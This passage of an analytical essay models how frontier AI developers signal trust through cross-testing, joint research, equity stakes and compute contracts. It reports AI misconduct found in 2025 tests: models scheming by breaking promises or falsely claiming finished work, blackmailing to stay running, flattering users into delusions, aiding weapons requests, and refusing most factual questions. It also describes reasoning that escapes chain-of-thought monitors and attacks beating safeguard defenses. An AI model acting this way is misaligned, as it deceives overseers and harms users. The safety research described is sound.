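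Passing the exemption would make refusals easier to interpret. A developer that declines to share a flaw or join a slowdown can now say that its lawyers advised against it. Suppose that under current law a friendly developer would decline 70 percent of the time and a hostile one 95 percent. A rival that had put the chance that the developer is friendly at 30 percent should lower it only to 24 percent after a refusal. If the exemption cut the refusal rates to 20 percent for a friendly developer and 90 percent for a hostile one, the same refusal should lower the estimate to 9 percent.

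## Testing each other's models

Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose which of their own flaws to report to each other. A developer that lets a rival test its models gives up that choice, because the rival may find flaws that the developer would rather not report. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

### The exercise of summer 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI developers. Anthropic ran its tests in June and July, according to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Both companies published their results on August 27, and OpenAI advised its readers to read Anthropic's report as well.

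| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models tested | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Access | Public interface for developers | Interface for developers |
| Main subjects | Obeying instructions in the right order of priority, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, factual accuracy, scheming | Helping with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
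| Main methods | Standard question sets and 13 simulated tasks | Thousands of simulated conversations run by Claude, and hand-built scenarios |

Anthropic and OpenAI tested only each other's released models. Each relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reported that both used developer interfaces. OpenAI did not offer outsiders a feature that some of Anthropic's usual tests relied on.

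### What OpenAI found in Claude

Claude did best at following instructions in the right order of priority. A business that builds on a model can give it standing instructions that users should not be able to override, such as to keep a password secret. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores on the easier of two secret-keeping tests, and Claude matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best models on the harder one.

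OpenAI's sharpest criticism concerned factual questions. It asked the models about real people and gave them short, deliberately difficult questions, without access to web search. Claude refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time. On the short questions about music, Sonnet 4 refused 81 percent and Opus 4 refused 62 percent. OpenAI agreed that a refusal is better than a false answer, but thought so many refusals made Claude less useful.

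On the short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In a made-up example, a model that refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets half of the rest right gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while a model that answers all 100 with the same accuracy gives 50 of each. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so Claude's refusal rate is as much a design difference as a fault.

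OpenAI used 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 altered forms, to test how well the models resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards. Claude scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. The summary at the start of the report still lists Claude as weaker in this area.

The tests for scheming put each model through 13 simulated tasks, 100 times each. In one, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that using it would produce a much better result. In another, it faces an impossible programming job and may falsely claim to have finished. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least overall, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with its reasoning switched on schemed more. There was almost no difference between the two companies' models. But OpenAI had designed nearly all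 the tasks to elicit scheming from its own smaller models, so they may have been easier for Claude.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most of its measures. Anthropic was much more critical of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which were far more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users do harm. These three models gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little or no persuasion.

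Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic also found sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, in every model except o3. In the worst cases, a model initially resisted a simulated user's delusions but later endorsed them. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Models from both companies also attempted blackmail to keep themselves running in contrived scenarios that gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

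These results may be biased. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the conversations, and a model may score related models too generously. Most of the tests also gave models their tools in a plain-text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic acknowledged both problems. It concluded that it was not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control from any of the models, but was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

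### What the exercise cost

The two companies put few secrets at risk, because any customer could already question the same models. OpenAI also found the tests straightforward to run. By the time the reports came out, it had replaced its older models with GPT-5, launched in early August. In its own report, OpenAI responded to several of Anthropic's criticisms by describing how GPT-5 had improved, so the exercise partly advertised the new product.

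The criticism posed a more serious risk. OpenAI's four models powered ChatGPT when the tests took place, and a rival said publicly that some of them would help plan a terrorist attack. VentureBeat reported that the companies hoped the results would help businesses choose between models, so a bad result could lose them sales.

Even so, a hostile developer would probably have taken part. Suppose that being believed friendly is worth $500 million, as in the earlier examples, and that the criticism costs each company $20 million in lost customers. Both a friendly and a hostile developer would accept that cost, and it might be lower for the hostile one. If the hostile developer counts half of its rival's loss as its own gain, its net cost is only $10 million. Agreeing to exchange criticism is therefore very weak evidence of goodwill.

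How the companies treated each other in their reports is better evidence. Anthropic ranked a competitor's model above one of its own. OpenAI checked its grader's work and reported errors that had counted against Claude. In one test, it based the main comparison on a setup that Claude supported, although its own models did better with an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacked. A hostile company might have done the same to make its criticisms more credible, or because others could repeat the tests. If a friendly company would be this fair 80 percent of the time and a hostile one 40 percent, a rival that had thought the company 30 percent likely to be friendly should raise that to 46 percent.

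It is unclear whether either company could veto the other's findings. Neither OpenAI's report nor the summary of Anthropic's report mentions a veto. Both companies let embarrassing results appear, so if they had vetoes, they did not use them to remove everything unflattering, though they could still have blocked the worst criticism.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude after the tests but before the results were published. The decision became public on August 1, 2025. According to the *Wired* story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, the cutoff had come on July 29.

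Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. According to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025), these terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, to measure progress and improve safety. It also pointed out that its own interface remained open to Anthropic.

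Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access to Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not make clear how the block would affect that work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Limiting access to those uses is hard to enforce because a developer could ask a rival's model the same 1,000 programming questions to compare safety, measure its own progress or look for techniques to copy.

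The episode is good evidence that Anthropic did not trust OpenAI with Claude for commercial purposes. Anthropic had shown the same caution earlier in 2025, when it cut off Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, after rumors that OpenAI might buy it. But a friendly developer might also enforce its terms against a competitor, and Anthropic did not cancel the joint publication. About four weeks after the cutoff, OpenAI publicly thanked Anthropic's researchers for their work. The two companies were evidently able to cooperate on safety research while quarreling over products.

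### The agreement that lapsed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a second joint exercise, though they came close to agreeing on one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks in September 2026. Earlier that year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for vulnerabilities and dangers, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story. Each company would have had interface access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

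In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, published on an investment site, Ehsan (2026) recounted that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the idea for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggested several obstacles. A rival with special access could learn a model's weaknesses and trade secrets, or train a cheaper model on its answers. A written warning from a rival would also be valuable evidence for anyone who sued the developer for releasing the model anyway.

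The trade-secret explanation fits the reported terms poorly, because the agreement covered only models that customers could already use. Fear of lawsuits is a better explanation. A developer can dismiss an anonymous complaint about its model, but it would struggle to explain to a jury why it ignored a documented warning from one of the few companies able to judge the model. The failure of the talks is weak evidence about either company's intentions, because fear of lawsuits would deter both friendly and hostile developers, and nobody outside the companies knows who ended the talks.

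Anthropic has meanwhile continued to test other companies' models without a joint exercise. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, it released Petri, an open-source tool for automated tests, in October 2025 and published a comparison of newer frontier models in January 2026. In July 2026, it published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified monitoring labels or coached whistleblowers. A company can do much of this work as an ordinary customer, so it doesn't need the rival's trust. A joint exercise on released models therefore adds fairly little, mainly the chance to test them with some filters relaxed.

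In a more ambitious proposal that same month, Musk suggested that leading developers hold a call about safety every few weeks and give each other a week or two of early access to new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest." The government would step in only if a company failed to address a problem that a rival had flagged. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that members of the Frontier Model Forum do not share unreleased models with one another.

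Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months." OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety issues, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Neither statement committed a company to hand over a model. Musk's proposal would also have suited a hostile developer that was behind, because that developer would have seen more advanced models than the ones it shared.

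### What would deter a hostile developer

Cross-testing would be more informative if the developers included unreleased models, gave testers access to internal work, waived any veto over the findings, and committed to a fixed schedule.

A released model has already been through whatever safety work its developer intended to do. An unreleased model may still have faults, and it may be further ahead than competitors realize. If a hostile developer planned to surprise competitors with a large lead, letting them test the model would reveal that lead while they still had time to respond. A friendly developer would also lose some of its surprise, but it would mind less if a rival benefited.

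A company could make the models it sells very safe but be less careful with those it uses for its own research. Testers would have a much better chance of catching this if they had internal access, including training records, monitoring logs and permission to interview staff.

A veto over publishing test results would protect a hostile developer even from thorough testers. The rival's testers would still know what they had found, so the developer would lose the rival's trust, but regulators, customers and courts would not learn of the findings. Without a veto, those outsiders could learn of them too, so the developer would risk much more than the rival's trust.

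With a fixed schedule, a developer can't invite testers only when everything is in order. The schedule also makes it obvious when a developer withdraws. OpenAI and Anthropic needed a new agreement for a second round of tests, and they could skip that round without breaking any public promise. If they had announced in 2025 that they would repeat the tests every six months, the company that ended them would have had to explain why.

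An example with invented numbers shows how the features depend on each other. Let D be what a developer expects to lose when a rival sees its work, after allowing for what it learns in return, and let q be the chance that testers discover a hostile developer's corner-cutting. Discovery costs it the $500 million gain from being believed and, if the testers can publish, another $700 million. Its expected gain from taking part without a veto, in millions of dollars, is

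500 × (1 − q) − D − 700 × q

With a veto, the last term disappears. A friendly developer has no corner-cutting to hide, so it gains 500 − D.

| Form of testing | D | q | Friendly developer's gain | Hostile developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models only, no veto | 10 | 5% | 490 | 430 |
| Unreleased models too, no veto | 40 | 20% | 460 | 220 |
| Unreleased models and internal access, no veto, dates chosen by the developer | 100 | 30% | 400 | 40 |
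| Unreleased models and internal access, fixed dates, veto | 100 | 70% | 400 | 50 |
| Unreleased models and internal access, fixed dates, no veto | 100 | 70% | 400 | −440 |

Only the last version keeps the hostile developer out. In that version, the developer would refuse whenever the chance of discovery was above one in three. With a veto, the chance would have to exceed 80 percent, so giving up the veto allows much weaker testing to keep the developer out.

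The largest uncertainty is D. A company with a long lead might have more than $500 million worth of secrets to protect, and would then refuse the testing even if it were friendly. The companies could reduce the loss by keeping the testers apart from their product teams, or by relying on the independent evaluators who already work inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that show each other unreleased products may appear to be coordinating their launches.

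A tester can also be hostile, and would have reason to exaggerate if its warning could delay a rival's launch. Anthropic released its test materials in 2025 so that others could use them. Releasing materials in this way would help outsiders check a disputed warning about a new model once they had access to the model. Giving the tester a right to publish would also be safer than giving it a right to block the release.

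Ehsan doubted that cross-testing could remain voluntary, because the first company to accept it would create written evidence against itself while its competitors had no such record. A law that required every frontier developer to take part would remove this disadvantage. Taking part would then reveal nothing about a developer, because it would be compulsory, but the testers' findings could still show which developers had been cutting corners. Ehsan also worried that, under mandatory testing, two dominant companies that certify each other could make it harder for smaller ones to compete while doing little to make anyone's models safer.

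## Joint papers and joint statements

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and each company published its own report, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Staff of competing developers also write papers together, and their companies sometimes issue joint statements. What a rival can learn from these papers and statements depends on what a developer gives up by publishing them.

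### What a joint publication gives away

A joint publication may contain a shared opinion, a safety method that every developer can use, or knowledge that helps a competitor build stronger models. A developer gives up almost nothing by sharing an opinion. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A developer can sign such a warning, or let its staff sign one like the employees' letter of July 2026, without revealing any research.

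The invented figures below compare the three in millions of dollars. The developer's own gain includes easier recruitment and whatever its rival shares in return, minus staff time and lost sales. A hostile developer again counts half of its rival's gain as its own loss.

| What the developer shares | Its own gain | Its rival's gain | Value to a friendly developer | Value to a hostile developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
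| An opinion | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A safety method | 15 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Knowledge for building stronger models | 10 | 200 | 10 | −90 |

Friendly and unfriendly developers would both share opinions and safety methods, so a developer shows that it is friendly only by helping a competitor build stronger models. This help can also make a race more dangerous.

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager modeled knowledge sharing as a way to prevent dangerous technology races. Rosenstock objected that they treated shared knowledge as a raw amount. In her view, knowledge consists of evidence and a framework for drawing conclusions from it, so the receiver learns different things from different pieces.

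The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, supports her objection. Suppose everyone knows that the leader has a capability of 2.0 and its rival 0.9. The leader can take every precaution, score 1.0 and still beat a rival that takes none. If it gives the rival research that raises the rival's capability to 1.4, it can be sure of winning only by cutting its safety below 0.6, which means a risk of disaster above 40 percent. Suppose both teams also get a safety method that halves how much precautions slow them down. The leader then scores 1.5 at full safety and can win without cutting it. A single number for shared knowledge would not show that the research made the race more dangerous while the safety method made it safer.

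### The 2025 paper on models' written reasoning

Many AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should use automated monitors to check this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Models sometimes state such plans openly, with phrases like "Let's hack".

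Monitoring works partly because, in the standard design, information moves through a model's layers in one direction. A long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. But developers could lose this view of a model's reasoning if they trained the model to make the text look good, if heavy training made the text drift from readable English, or if they adopted designs that let models do more of their reasoning internally.

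The paper had 41 authors, including 11 from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from Meta. Most of the others worked at independent research groups or the UK government's AI Security Institute. None worked at xAI. The authors made three requests of frontier developers:

1. Develop standard tests of how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor.
2. Publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.
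3. Consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Only the third could require a developer to give up much, since it might mean going back to an earlier version of a model or abandoning a more efficient design. The paper left that decision to developers and accepted that a developer might sacrifice a little monitorability for a large improvement in a model's behavior. It also revealed few secrets. Five of the six OpenAI authors had already published a paper on the subject in March 2025. A hostile company would have had little reason to stop its staff from signing.

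The joint paper could still help with a coordination problem. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) noted that developers may hesitate to invest in readable reasoning unless they know that their competitors will too. Like the employees' letter, the joint paper may ease such doubts slightly by showing that a rival's senior researchers share the concern.

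### What the companies did next

The authors' employers largely acted on the first two requests. OpenAI developed 13 tests of monitorability and later released data and code so that other developers could use them. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* called for similar tests and advised developers, all else equal, not to train the reasoning to "look nice". The companies fund the Forum, so its advice is somewhat better evidence of their views than a paper by individual employees.

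Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported how much a monitor improves when it can read the reasoning. They reported only partially on four other matters:

- whether outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design;
- how readable the reasoning is;
- whether it reflects what the model actually computes;
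- how much harmful behavior escapes the monitor.

The companies also used different definitions and tests, so a rival can't easily compare their results.

Raw reasoning and design details are the most commercially sensitive items on this list. A competitor could train its own model on the reasoning, and Anthropic has warned that information about designs could easily leak. Sharing this information with a rival would show considerable trust, but it would also give the rival knowledge for building stronger models. Davies and Bearman therefore recommended limiting access to qualified third parties, such as evaluators working inside the companies.

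OpenAI faced the third request in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. It reported in the model's system card "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, and it was much better at controlling the reasoning it did write. Earlier that year, Korbak, Carroll and Baker had described such control as an early warning sign, though they thought it unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

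A new design may be part of the reason. Tech Brew explained that a model with "recurrent depth" loops its internal calculations instead of spelling out every step, so it does more computation per word. Astra reportedly uses the technique only to a limited degree, and OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. OpenAI said that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model to violate security and safety restrictions, and that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research.

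OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper. At Astra's launch, he said that OpenAI would not accept a loss of monitoring ability "beyond a certain level" and would "withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence," according to TechRadar. Rivals can't check this promise because the level is unstated. They also can't say that OpenAI ignored the 2025 paper, which asked developers only to consider monitorability and report on it. OpenAI did report the decline, which hurt its reputation somewhat. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also disclosed growing difficulty in monitoring their newest or strongest models.

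These disclosures are good evidence of honesty, but they may weaken coordination. A developer has less reason to give up a more efficient design if it learns that its rival has released a less monitorable model.

More precise disclosures might help. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt and two co-authors for developers to report a model's "opaque serial depth", the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. If an outside body verified the figure, a rival could learn how much hidden reasoning the model can do without learning much about how to build it.

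### Researchers and their employers

A joint paper may show only that some researchers at rival companies get on well. Korbak and colleagues stated that their views were not necessarily those of their institutions. As Rosenstock put it, people can make an ethical statement honestly and it can still be "completely useless" as a signal from their company. She also warned that developers might "launder" signals through academic channels, even by accident, making commercial messages look like disinterested research.

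*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, included authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defenses meant to stop people from bypassing a model's safeguards or planting malicious instructions in the text it reads. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the papers introducing them had mostly reported success rates near zero. The results are useful to every developer, and the employers gave away little because the defenses were already public. Milad Nasr of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had both worked at Google DeepMind, so the collaboration may owe more to that connection than to trust between their companies.

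Counting co-authors could overstate how closely companies work together. The 2025 paper on written reasoning has 151 pairs of co-authors from different companies among Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but many of those people may never have worked together closely.

Employers can discourage staff from publishing with a competitor. But a company that did so would find it harder to recruit researchers who want to publish, so even a hostile company has a reason to allow it. A paper is better evidence about a company when its authors run the company's research, as Pachocki does at OpenAI. But rivals could not tell from his signature in 2025 whether OpenAI would release a model like Astra.

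### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on December 5, 2026, about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The companies posted nearly identical texts, each putting its own name first. Both withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

Each company gave up some credit by doing so. Anthropic had claimed such credit before. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards on November 30, and that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical.

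The July attacks did not affect any system in use, so Anthropic could safely publish them. The December statement concerned weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, including the companies' own systems, and publishing the methods could have helped attackers. The companies also had less credit to lose by withholding the methods than a lone discoverer would, because if one had published, the other could have announced its own discovery the next day. By hiding the dates, they avoided a dispute over who was first and did not reveal when their unreleased models had become this capable.

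Staying silent also helped their standing with the government, which they had consulted about "what to disclose and when". Three days earlier, eight companies, including Google, Apple, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, had jointly backed the government's call for faster encryption upgrades. Caputo and colleagues reported that the December 5 statement was part of a coordinated effort to calm fears after a week of confusing warnings. The White House circulated it with a statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who tied responsible conduct by the companies to the White House accord. The main audiences were therefore the public, investors and the government.

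Each company had to rely on the other to stay quiet, but this required little trust. Suppose that breaking the silence would have earned a company $50 million in publicity and cost it $500 million in lost government goodwill and damage to its systems. Even a hostile company that stood to gain another $100 million from its rival's embarrassment would have stayed quiet.

The statement does not mention whether the companies showed each other their methods, which would be much better evidence. Both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Sharing a method would help the other company test its safeguards, but it would also reveal what an unreleased model could do and perhaps how researchers got the model to do it.

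Suppose that a friendly company would share its method with a rival 30 percent of the time, and a hostile company would do so 5 percent of the time. A rival that initially saw a 30 percent chance that the company was friendly should raise that estimate to 72 percent if the company shared the method, but lower it only to 24 percent if the company refused. Refusal is weaker evidence because even a friendly company could reasonably decide that fewer people should know how to break the internet's cryptography.

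## Ownership stakes and supply contracts between rivals

A joint paper or statement barely changes each company's payoffs, so at most it reveals what the company already wanted, whereas a financial tie can change what a company wants. If Google owns part of Anthropic, it gains when Anthropic succeeds, even if it bought the shares without any goodwill. The stake can therefore lower Google's enmity toward Anthropic without revealing how strong it was before.

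### How a stake lowers enmity

In the race model, a developer gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, so e is the gap between winning and losing. As an illustration, suppose that the whole gap is money that goes to the winner's shareholders, and that the developer owns a share σ of its rival. If the rival wins, the developer collects σ × e through its shares, and its payoff becomes

1 − e + σe = 1 − e(1 − σ)

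The gap falls from e to e(1 − σ). If e = 0.8 and σ = 0.14, about the share of Anthropic that Google and Amazon each own, the gap falls to 0.8 × 0.86, or about 0.69.

The table applies this to the earlier race example. The last column shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will keep to safe practice before it will do the same.

| Enmity without a stake | Share of the rival owned | Enmity with the stake | Trust needed |
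|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 0.80 | No amount is enough |
| 0.8 | 14% | 0.69 | No amount is enough |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.60 | 57% |
| 0.6 | None | 0.60 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 0.52 | 9% |

The developer that starts at 0.8 still cuts safety when it holds a 14 percent stake in its rival, although the stake shrinks its gain from exploiting a careful rival from 0.012 to 0.002. It would have to own more than a sixth of the rival for trust to make any difference. For the developer that starts at 0.6, a 14 percent stake nearly removes the need for trust. Stakes of this size help most between companies that were already close to cooperating.

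The formula assumes that the prize is worth the same whoever wins it, that the owner keeps its shares until the race ends, and that its leaders value a dollar from those shares like any other dollar. It also assumes that no part of e comes from prestige or power, which shares don't give their owner. If half of the 0.8 comes from prestige and power, a 14 percent stake lowers enmity only to 0.74.

The effect is also one-sided, because Google's stake gives Anthropic no share of Google's success and so leaves Anthropic's enmity towards Google unchanged. The stake doesn't make Google mind a win by OpenAI any less, and it may even encourage Google to help Anthropic beat OpenAI, which could speed up the race.

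### Who owns what

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the final prospectus for the two companies' stakes. The figures for stakes in OpenAI come from IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026) for Microsoft, and from a *Financial Times* report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* for Amazon.

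| Owner | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | About 5% |
| Google | 13.4% | – |
| Microsoft | $5 billion invested in November 2025, plus shares bought at the listing | About 27% |

Amazon also holds notes, which are loans it can convert into Anthropic shares. Converting all of them would give it 23.6 percent, close to the 25 percent in the illustration. A 12 percent ownership cap prevents that for now, and Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the listing. Google's cap is 14.99 percent, according to *Adding it Up*, a newsletter analysis of the companies' filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

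The stakes bring almost no control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to go public, describes a class of stock, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that carries no votes except where the law requires them. These shares generally convert to voting stock when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The co-founders' company has 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Google therefore can't order Anthropic to slow down or share its safety research. This lack of control doesn't affect the formula, which depends only on who gets the money, but selling the stake would. If Google sold because it expected to win the race, its enmity would return to the original level just when restraint mattered most.

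Amazon and Google's purchase of the shares was poor evidence of friendliness, because the shares were such a good investment that a hostile company would gladly have bought them too. By Lichtenberg's figures, the two companies have together invested about $51 billion and have a paper gain of roughly $260 billion. A hostile company may even have had more reason to buy, because a stake insures its owner against losing to the rival, and that insurance is worth most to a company that losing would hurt badly.

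The terms also look commercial. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). When Microsoft invested its $5 billion, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft has committed $13 billion to OpenAI, which agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services (陆, 2026, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*). In the quarter to September 30, Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

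### Hostages in exchange

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson studied how companies protect a trade that leaves them exposed to each other. Each side can give the other a hostage, meaning something it would lose if it broke off the relationship. Hostages can screen partners beforehand, because a company that plans to cheat is less willing to give one. They can also restrain partners afterwards. Only screening reveals low enmity, since a restrained company may still want its rival to fail.

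One of Williamson's cases involved competing oil companies in Canada that supplied each other with fuel in different regions. An official inquiry suspected that these swaps weakened competition. Williamson replied that they could also serve a legitimate purpose, since a company that depended on its rival in one region would hesitate to cut that rival off in another.

AI developers now depend on each other for computing power. The table shows Anthropic's largest commitments to companies that sell competing models. The last column, from Cape Fear Advisors, compares a year's payments with the supplier's total revenue.

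| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Yearly value as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | 2.1% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 63% |

The Microsoft figure is from Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*.

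Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the payments will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. SpaceX therefore appears to have by far the most to lose. But in June, SpaceX assured the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because computing power was scarce, as quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If that is right, SpaceX could replace the revenue, so the risk of losing it gives SpaceX only a weak incentive to cooperate. The same shortage would make it hard for Anthropic to replace the capacity.

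Suppose that losing the capacity would cost Anthropic $10 billion, and that a hostile SpaceX counts half of this as its own gain. If SpaceX needed two months to find another customer at the same price, ending the contract would cost it $6.2 billion, more than the $5 billion gain, so it would keep supplying Anthropic. If it could line up a new customer during the notice period, leaving would cost it nothing and it would keep the whole gain. The contract therefore restrains a hostile supplier only when customers are hard to replace. If demand for computing power collapsed, SpaceX would depend on Anthropic instead, because Anthropic could rent cheaply elsewhere while SpaceX's data centers stood idle.

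Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, but not before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Elon Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX apparently wanted to be free to leave, which doesn't signal trust. It also had a practical reason to rent out its Colossus 1 data center. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that the company had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when connecting the site to its others. Google also rents from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month, and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

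SpaceX's behavior after the first notice dates will be a better test of its intentions. If another customer offers the same price and SpaceX keeps supplying Anthropic, it will have passed up a low-cost chance to hurt a competitor.

Anthropic depends more on the cloud companies than they do on it. Losing Anthropic as a customer would barely reduce Amazon's revenue. The cloud companies provide Anthropic with a sales channel as well as computing power, and in the first nine months of 2026, about 44 percent of its revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic must also pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage", so leaving would be expensive.

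Google's shares in Anthropic give it a much stronger reason to keep supplying chips than its contracts do. The shares are worth about $147 billion. If cutting off the supply reduced Anthropic's value by 20 percent, Google would lose about $29 billion on them, compared with the roughly $16.5 billion it expects from Anthropic in an average year. This makes Google's reliability as a supplier weaker evidence of friendliness, because a hostile owner would also want to protect its investment.

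But a supplier can harm a rival without cutting off its supply. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first and may learn things that help their competing products. A few late deliveries would hurt Google far less than a cutoff would, and Anthropic would struggle to prove a hostile motive.

Anthropic reduces this risk by spreading its purchases. Its May 2026 statement, republished by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC (2026), lists new agreements with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. The prospectus describes Anthropic's computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests that the company can move work between suppliers. This is prudent, but it also makes Anthropic less dependent on each supplier, which weakens the mutual dependence that Williamson's argument relies on.

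The contracts may also increase Anthropic's own enmity, because a company with large fixed bills has more to lose from a rival's success than one that can cut its spending when sales fall. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $276 billion, which it would still owe if it came second in the race, or slowed down and lost sales.

### Whether part-owners compete less hard

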